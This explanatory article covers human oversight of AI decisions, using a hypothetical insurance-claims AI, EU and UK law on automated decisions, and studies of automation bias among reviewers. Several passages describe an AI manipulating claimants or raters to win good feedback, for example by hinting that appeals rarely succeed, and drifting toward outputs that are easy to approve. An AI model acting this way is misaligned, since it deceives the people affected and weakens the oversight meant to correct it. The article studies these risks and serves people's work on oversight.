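# Human oversight of AI decisions: expert review, user feedback and manipulation

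## What does it mean to put a human in the loop of an AI decision?

Human oversight of AI decisions means having people check, correct or stop what an automated system decides. Organisations rely on it where AI systems read medical scans, screen job applicants or settle insurance claims. Reviewers, usually experts in the field, check the AI's decisions and can change them. The people who use the system, or whose cases it decides, give user feedback through ratings, reactions, corrections and appeals, and through behaviour such as abandoning a form halfway.

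The term "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give two examples from computer science. One is an annotator who, at a learning system's repeated request, labels the training examples it is least certain about. The other is a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator's labels shape the model, but only the manager could decide someone's case, and might never do so.

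### One claim, from proposal to retraining

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI that decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a day. The AI is a language model, a program that reads and writes text. It reads the claim file, proposes to pay or refuse, and writes a letter explaining the reasons to the claimant. Some proposals go to a human reviewer before they take effect. Claimants can rate any decision from one to five stars, and they can appeal.

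A woman claims €3,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by water. Her policy covers damage from a burst pipe but not from a leak that has lasted months. The AI proposes refusing the claim, giving a slow leak as the reason. The reviewer, a claims handler who knows water damage well, can order payment instead. He reads the summary but misses a note at the back of the file in which the plumber wrote that the joint failed overnight, and he approves the refusal. The woman gives the refusal letter one star and appeals. A second reviewer finds the plumber's note and orders payment. The insurer keeps a record of each step, and three months later its engineers retrain the AI on that quarter's records.

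Human input can stop or change the decision on this claim. Separately, it can change decisions on later claims through training. The first reviewer had full power over the claim but let the error pass. The star rating did not change the payment and has an effect only once engineers train on it. The appeal got the floor paid for and also added a correction to the records.

Those records conflict, since they hold both an approval of the refusal and a reversal of it. If the engineers count every approval as a sign that the AI got the claim right, they will train it to repeat the error. The same goes for every mistaken refusal that a claimant was too tired to appeal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this risk in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. A tired overseer approves quickly, the approval enters the training data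 as evidence of success, and the system can drift towards outputs that are easy to approve without much scrutiny. They argue that this can happen but do not measure how often it does.

Retraining is only one way a human's response to a single case can affect later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI's wrong output for one patient and also reports the pattern to colleagues with wider authority. A governance committee can then limit the AI to certain groups of patients. In other settings, human review can affect only later cases. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read records of chats between students and an AI and give structured feedback on its answers after the students have received them.

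For Baum and Laux, the effect a review can have depends on whether the person can still act before the decision takes effect, not on how much time has passed. If the insurer held its letters overnight, a reviewer who read them the next morning could still spare the claimant an appeal, but one who audited letters sent last week could not, however fast she worked.

In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask whether the human acts during training or during decision-making, because "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". This seems right, since retraining protects later claimants on average but does nothing for the one whose claim is being decided. They also hold that systems that learn interactively from people are far from being deployed in consequential settings. That seems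 too strong for language models, because developers commonly train them on human feedback and, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, often judge deployed agents by how users respond to them.

### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, whereas a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. If the person does nothing because she is away or busy, the decision waits when she is a gate but takes effect when she is a switch.

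Baum and Laux find this break between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The levels are adjacent, but if the insurer's reviewer is inattentive, claimants wait longer at level 5, while at level 6 they receive refusals that nobody has checked.

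If the insurer put reviewers in the loop for all 10,000 claims, no error would reach a claimant unless a person had approved it. But letters could go out no faster than people read files, and the reviews would become less reliable as the workload grew. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest kind, and add that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

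With a human on the loop, the insurer might send each letter after two hours unless a reviewer stops it. Claimants get quick answers, and reviewers can spend their time on files that look unusual. But any error reviewers miss takes effect, and Darapaneni and colleagues name fading vigilance and alert fatigue as the ways this arrangement fails.

They also describe a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results but not individual cases. The head of claims might forbid automatic refusals above €5,000 and read the refusal rates each month. This takes almost no time per claim and works at any volume, but the claim of the woman with the ruined floor would barely change those rates, if at all. Baum and Laux class setting limits in advance as a form of on-the-loop control, which they call anticipatory. They consider it useful where machines act too fast for anyone to step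 in. For example, someone can set the sensitivity of emergency braking beforehand, since a driver cannot supervise it while it happens.

The same car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless she objects. So the labels fit single decisions better than whole systems, and an organisation can mix them. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest doing this according to the stakes, with people over the loop to approve a deployment, on the loop to monitor it, and in the loop for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

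In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described a human in the loop as the current default. Many foresaw a move to on-the-loop oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't approve each decision. One, discussing the energy industry, said that growing confidence would let firms "incrementally release the human". A practitioner in defence surveillance faced a stricter limit, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. These interviews are evidence of what practitioners expect, but only weak evidence of what firms have done.

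### Where the idea came from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and each field added a different meaning to it.

Engineers of aircraft, industrial plants and remote-controlled machines wanted an operator who could step in when automation failed. Wilson and colleagues think a drawing by Sheridan and his co-authors may show one of the earliest loops. In it, sensors feed a controller that drives a machine, and an extended circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the whole system. Information flowed one way and instructions flowed back, which made it a real loop. In 1991 Billings described "management by consent", an approach to automation that requires the pilot's involvement and so keeps the pilot at least partly aware of what is going on. The phrase has since become looser in everyday English, where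 keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information, normally without expecting them to act on it. A reviewer who sees an AI's refusals on a screen but has no time to change any is in the loop only in this everyday sense.

In the debate about weapons, the issue was who gives the command to use force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon can be overridden by a human operator, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch treated some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that it amounted to none. The Pentagon called an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", according to Human Rights Watch's *Review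 of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013). Lawmakers in other fields have since set their own conditions for when a human's presence counts.

The distinction between a human initiating an action and monitoring it still matters in military targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, reports on a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes current systems as in the loop, with a human initiating each action, and expected future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that, for now, a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

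In machine learning, the human in the loop is an annotator. People label examples, engineers train a model on the labels, and the annotators influence decisions only through that model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that one person now holds all three roles. The user of an AI agent must prevent harm, as an aircraft operator does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons officer does, while her clicks may serve as training data. The first reviewer at the insurer was in much the same position when he approved the refusal.

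### How ratings become training

When an annotator labels an insurance claim "pay", engineers have a right answer to train the AI on. A letter explaining the decision has no single right version, so engineers ask people which of two drafts they prefer, or collect star ratings. Suppose the AI writes two letters refusing the same claim. One quotes the policy exclusion and explains how to appeal, while the other is warm and vague and doesn't mention appeals. Many claimants who saw both might well prefer the warm one.

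Engineers turn these judgements into a reward signal, the number that training is meant to increase. Training needs scores for far more drafts than people can read, so engineers often build a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring drafts more likely. Preference tuning is the broader term for training a language model to make highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

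In these steps, nobody checks whether the refusal was correct unless the raters did. Engineers can learn much more from a reviewer's correction than from a star rating, because the correction contains the right decision and perhaps the reason for it. A user might give one star for a wrong decision, a correct decision that hurt them, a cold letter or a slow payment.

### What experts know and what users see

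Reviewers and claimants differ as sources of judgement in ways that partly offset each other.

| | Reviewers | Claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Policy terms, typical damage, past cases | Their own circumstances; seldom the policy wording |
| Cost to the insurer | Paid working time for every file | Close to nothing per rating; an appeal costs a reviewer's time |
| Number | As many as the insurer employs | Up to 10,000 a day, if everyone responded |
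| Independence | No stake in the single claim, but on the insurer's payroll | A direct interest in being paid |
| What they can observe | The file, the AI's proposal, patterns across many claims | What happened in the kitchen, the letter, the consequences |

The claimant knew that the pipe had burst overnight but may not have known that this made the damage insurable. A reviewer knows the rule but has to find the fact in the file. An appeal is useful because it combines the claimant's fact with the reviewer's knowledge of the rule, but it does this only for valid claims that were refused. The insurer's 200 daily mistakes also include payments for claims that the policy excludes, and very few people report those. If the engineers retrained the AI on appeals alone, it would learn to refuse less often, and its mistaken payments would go unnoticed or increase.

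Expert reviewers' independence is less secure than it appears in the table. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted, and to drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. An insurer that pays reviewers for each file they close rewards volume, even if it doesn't intend to. Reviewers may also accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. Baum and Laux describe a dependence that develops more slowly. In their hypothetical example, a clinician who has long overseen an early-warning system in intensive care has come to perceive danger in the system's terms, so she reasons partly with what she learned from it even when she overrides it.

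The user of an AI agent may also have to do the reviewing that an expert would otherwise do. For example, someone who asks an agent to reorganise a company's files must judge each step that needs her approval. She has an interest in approving each one because she wants the job done, and she may not know enough to recognise when she should refuse.

### Two senses of "user manipulation"

Once feedback changes a system, users can manipulate the system and the system can manipulate users. Writers call both "user manipulation". A model manipulates users when it influences them by deception or by exploiting their weaknesses, in this case to obtain good ratings. The insurer's AI would be doing this if its letters hinted that appeals rarely succeed, because claimants who believe they were treated fairly give more stars. This could happen without anyone at the insurer wanting such letters. Mitchell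 and colleagues see this risk wherever what engineers measure, such as approval, differs from what they want, and they warn that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

Feedback poisoning is when users submit dishonest feedback to change how the system behaves for others. A group of claimants might agree to give one star to every refusal, including those they know to be correct, so that the retrained AI approves claims more readily. An angry claimant who gives one star to a correct refusal is being honest, not poisoning the feedback, if she believes the refusal was wrong, though her rating can push the training in the same direction.

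## What must be true for a human review to count as oversight?

The insurer's first reviewer had the authority to order payment for the ruined floor, but he missed the plumber's note and approved the mistaken refusal. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define a person's oversight as effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This means the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when it should change, control her own attention and actions, and want to do the job properly.

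### How a review fails when one condition is missing

Causal power means that the reviewer's actions can affect the risk. How much power she needs depends on the setting. The supervisor of a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who checks an AI's recommendations on university applicants may only need to be free to disregard them. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The insurer's reviewer would lack causal power if she found the plumber's note and clicked "pay", but the system had already sent the refusal and only stored her correction for the next audit. The claimant would still be refused, even though the reviewer was alert, well informed and on the claimant's side.

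Managers can take away a reviewer's power to change decisions without altering the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could formally override it. But some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

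Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. The knowledge need not be perfect. If the reviewer's screen shows only the AI's summary, which gives a slow leak as the cause and doesn't mention the plumber, she will approve the refusal. She could have changed it and would have wanted to, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to.

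Self-control means the reviewer can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Lack of sleep can take this away, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The insurer's reviewer may have the whole file open and know water damage well, but at the end of a long shift she looks at the plumber's note without taking it in. The EDPS cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber, whose system did too little to make sure the driver was watching the road.

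A reviewer has fitting intentions if she aims to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. If the insurer pays her a bonus for keeping payouts low, she may read and understand the note but still approve the refusal. If she also has full power over the claim, she could do more harm than having no reviewer, by reversing payments that the AI got right. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but says that more satisfying work could make good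 intentions more likely.

The conditions are most useful for working out what to repair. The first reviewer's mistake could have come from a screen that hid the back of the file, from exhaustion, or from being paid per closed file, and a better screen would only help with the first cause. The conditions are less useful for deciding whether a review is good enough, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". An insurer that wants to know whether four minutes per file is enough has to measure how many errors its reviewers find in that time.

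### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, turns most of these conditions into duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14(1) requires providers, the firms that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

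| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a claims reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the AI tends to mistake burst pipes for slow leaks |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Practising on files that contain planted errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "90% confident" refers to the cause of the damage or to the whole refusal |
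| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Ordering payment when the AI has proposed a refusal |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Stopping all letters on a day when the AI refuses every storm claim |

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

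Sterz and colleagues link clauses (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and clauses (a) and (c) to epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions, although the threat of fines gives organisations a reason to comply. The list also covers the system's output but not its input. In the case of the ruined floor, the decisive fact was in the plumber's note, so a reviewer who interpreted the AI's proposal correctly but hadn't seen the note could still approve a wrong refusal.

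The Act's *Article 26*, which the European Commission has published online, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For many high-risk uses, deployers must also tell people that an AI is making or assisting decisions about them.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make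 their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in mid-2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

The hypothetical insurer would probably fall outside the high-risk category too. Annex III covers insurers only when they use AI to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, excludes the management of health insurance claims, and a claim for a kitchen floor is even further from what Annex III covers. An AI used to decide on unemployment benefit would be high-risk, even if it only made recommendations to a case handler.

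### When a signature leaves a decision automated

Data protection law does apply to the insurer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

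Whether Article 22 covers the refusal then depends on the word "solely". If a reviewer's signature were enough to take a refusal out of Article 22, the insurer could hire someone to sign 10,000 letters a day. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

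In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a harder case, in which one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. She asked SCHUFA for details of the score, but it gave her only a general outline and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have lacked protection, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency could deny making the decision.

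If the insurer bought fraud scores from an outside firm and its handlers refused nearly every claim above a certain score, the same reasoning could make the score itself the decision, even if the handlers signed each refusal. The judgment does not define how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, so an insurer whose handlers depart from the score in one case out of five could not be sure whether the score counts as the decision.

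The United Kingdom has since moved away from the EU's approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

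Meaningful involvement matters less in Britain than it used to, because organisations now have more freedom to decide without it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). An organisation must tell people about decisions made this way, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the reform removed the old right for every decision that does not use "special category" data, such as health records. A British insurer could therefore let its AI refuse the claim for the floor with no reviewer,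 as long as it offered these safeguards.

The appeal would be one of them, but it would not turn the original refusal into a human decision, however carefully the second reviewer worked, because the AI had already made that decision before she became involved. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* likewise tells employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

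The details could still change, because ministers can make regulations that define which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the earlier version available until the new one is final. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

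### The assumptions that the EDPS rejected

Both bodies of law rely on a person who can do what the rules describe. In its September 2025 report, the EDPS found twelve common assumptions about such people and their systems too optimistic. The report does not offer legal interpretation.

Two of these assumptions concern the technology, and both can be wrong. One is that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, but conditions vary in ways that designers don't foresee. The other is that the system will hand unusual cases to a human, but a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on. The insurer's AI also wouldn't refer the floor claim to anyone if it were wrongly confident about the slow leak.

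The EDPS also argued that automation can affect human judgement, so a decision can still be automated when a human supervises the system. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

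Oversight also assumes that operators have the authority to override a system and working controls for doing so. An operator may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right, or may get information too late to act. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

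Combining people with machines does not reliably produce better decisions either, since the combination can be both slow and inflexible, with the slowness coming from the people and the inflexibility from the machine. The EDPS is more guarded about explanations of an AI's reasoning, which can help people understand routine cases but may reveal little about the unusual ones where oversight matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed output more convincing. Oversight cannot make up for a defective system either. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

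The remaining assumptions are that operators know what to do, can do it and have appropriate intentions. Organisations often don't tell operators clearly when to intervene. Operators may also have to take over suddenly after long periods of watching, which people do badly. On intentions, the EDPS cites Robodebt and a Joint Research Centre study in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

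The EDPS selected these failures to illustrate its argument, so they are good evidence that each assumption can be false, but not of how often it is.

### Does requiring a human make matters worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world that variously restrict fully automated decisions, or require human discretion or meaningful human input. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them. If so, the policies create a false sense of security, and a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that someone will check it. Vendors and agencies can then blame its errors on the people who were supposed to catch them.

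The insurer could benefit in the same way. When journalists ask about its 200 wrong decisions a day, the head of claims can say that a trained handler approves every refusal, which eases the pressure to improve the AI. If the woman with the ruined floor sues, the insurer can point to the handler's name on the approval in her file.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the pilots had to take over abruptly when the autopilot disconnected. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver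 was at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had designed a job that made such a lapse likely.

The four conditions help separate fair from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control regarding it. A handler who could see only the AI's summary was therefore not responsible for missing the plumber's note, whatever the file records. People in that position seem to sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An employer or a court might still blame them.

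Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the system. He does not conclude that organisations should let algorithms decide alone. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They also cite studies in which operators identified errors made by automated systems.

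Human review also has uses besides catching errors. One is discretion. Suppose the insurer's policy requires customers to report damage within 14 days, and a man reports a burst pipe on day 20 because he was in hospital. The AI correctly applies the rule and refuses his claim, but a reviewer can decide that the rule was not meant for him. Another use is contestability, which lets a claimant present facts missing from the file to someone who can act on them. Green's argument has less force here because neither benefit depends on a reviewer spotting rare mistakes among mostly correct decisions. But neither requires a person to approve all 10,000 claims, so they are a stronger reason to have a good appeals process than to have a person approve every decision.

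Human review can also provide a responsible person who has to give the claimant reasons and answer for them. This is the weakest of the replies when the insurer has only put a name on the file. A handler can fairly answer for the refusal if she has the whole file, time to read it and permission to disagree. If she has none of these, the managers who designed her job remain responsible.

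## Do expert reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, and what helps them?

To find out whether its reviewers help, the insurer has to count the errors they add as well as the errors they remove. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that she detects. Her false override rate is the share of its right decisions that she wrongly changes. If she correctly repairs every error she detects, her work lowers the total number of errors only when:

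catch rate × AI error rate > false override rate × (1 − AI error rate)

The left side is the number of errors she removes per claim, and the right side is the number she adds.

If an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 12 and misses 8. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds almost 20 new errors. Claimants then receive about 28 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without review.

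The reviewer finds most of the AI's errors and leaves 98% of its correct decisions alone, but she still adds more errors than she fixes because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. If she catches 60% of the errors, she can wrongly change only about 1.2% of the correct decisions, or 12 in 980, and still break even. At her current rate of 2%, she would have to catch 98% of the errors to break even.

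The same reviewer would be valuable if the AI were worse. If it got 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong, she would reduce the errors to 58. She stops being useful when the AI's error rate falls to about 3.2%, so if an insurer improves its AI but not its reviewers, review may eventually make its decisions worse.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but the insurer may not. Suppose the AI's 20 errors are all wrongful refusals, and the reviewer's false overrides are all payments the policy excludes. If the insurer thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as an undeserved payment, it should keep the reviewer, because correcting 12 refusals outweighs making 20 undeserved payments.

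### Why capable reviewers miss errors

A reviewer with automation bias lets the AI's recommendation replace her own search for evidence. She reads "slow leak", remembers that the AI is usually right, and approves the refusal without opening the plumber's note. Her decision is usually correct, because the AI is right 98% of the time. But she misses the AI's mistakes in the other 2%, which the insurer employs her to catch.

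Anchoring affects even reviewers who examine the evidence. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer that a leak was slow may search the file for signs of a slow leak and mistake an ambiguous stain for one. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own.

The absence of a warning can mislead people too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, it suggests that an insurer whose AI marks suspicious claims should worry that its reviewers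 may miss fraud in the unmarked ones.

Rare errors also make it hard to stay alert. At four minutes per file, the insurer's reviewer meets a wrong decision about once every three hours and twenty minutes. When she approves a file after a quick glance, she is nearly always right, and nobody tells her about the exceptions until a claimant appeals. Users of AI agents have a similar problem, known as approval fatigue, when they have to approve one request after another.

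Incorrect advice from people can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent. A handler who checks a colleague's proposals could therefore make the same mistakes as one who checks an AI's.

### What experts do with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

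| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the 40 images correctly, or 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups did worse than that on average, and the very experienced group barely did better. All three groups missed most of the wrong suggestions and gave the wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the images with correct suggestions.

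The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but its percentages are only weak evidence of how often this happens and shouldn't be used to predict errors in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Frequent errors could make people more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences could make them less careful.

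Experience seems to help, though the studies disagree about how much. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was misleading. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In malignant cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was misleading.

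*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had a similar result with brain scans. On scans that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

Both studies were small. One had ten residents in each training group, and the other had nine readers in total. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), yet they gave the wrong rating to more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. An insurer would be unwise to have its newest handlers check the AI, but it can't rely on senior handlers to catch the mistakes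 either.

Written advice from a language model can mislead physicians in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20).

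Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, each flawed recommendation lowered the average score on its case by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone.

### When a reliable AI goes wrong

Reviewers may also have to notice that a system they have come to trust is getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, after learning that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten,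 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Over the same four blocks, the participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% to 58.3%.

In the first block, participants scored below the 90% they would have got by accepting every AI answer, because they introduced more errors than they removed. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the sounds without it.

The last block shows how little participants had noticed. There, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by choosing the other. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

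Physicians who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in those first judgements as the experiment went on, even though the judgements were no less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians should have questioned the system rather than themselves.

The decline was steeper than most that a hospital would see, and it always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue, which makes the result harder to interpret. Participants knew each patient's sex and age group and where on the body the recording was made, but had no other clinical information, such as vital signs. However, they weren't tired, rushed or responsible for a ward, pressures that Schlicker and colleagues expect to make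 detection harder.

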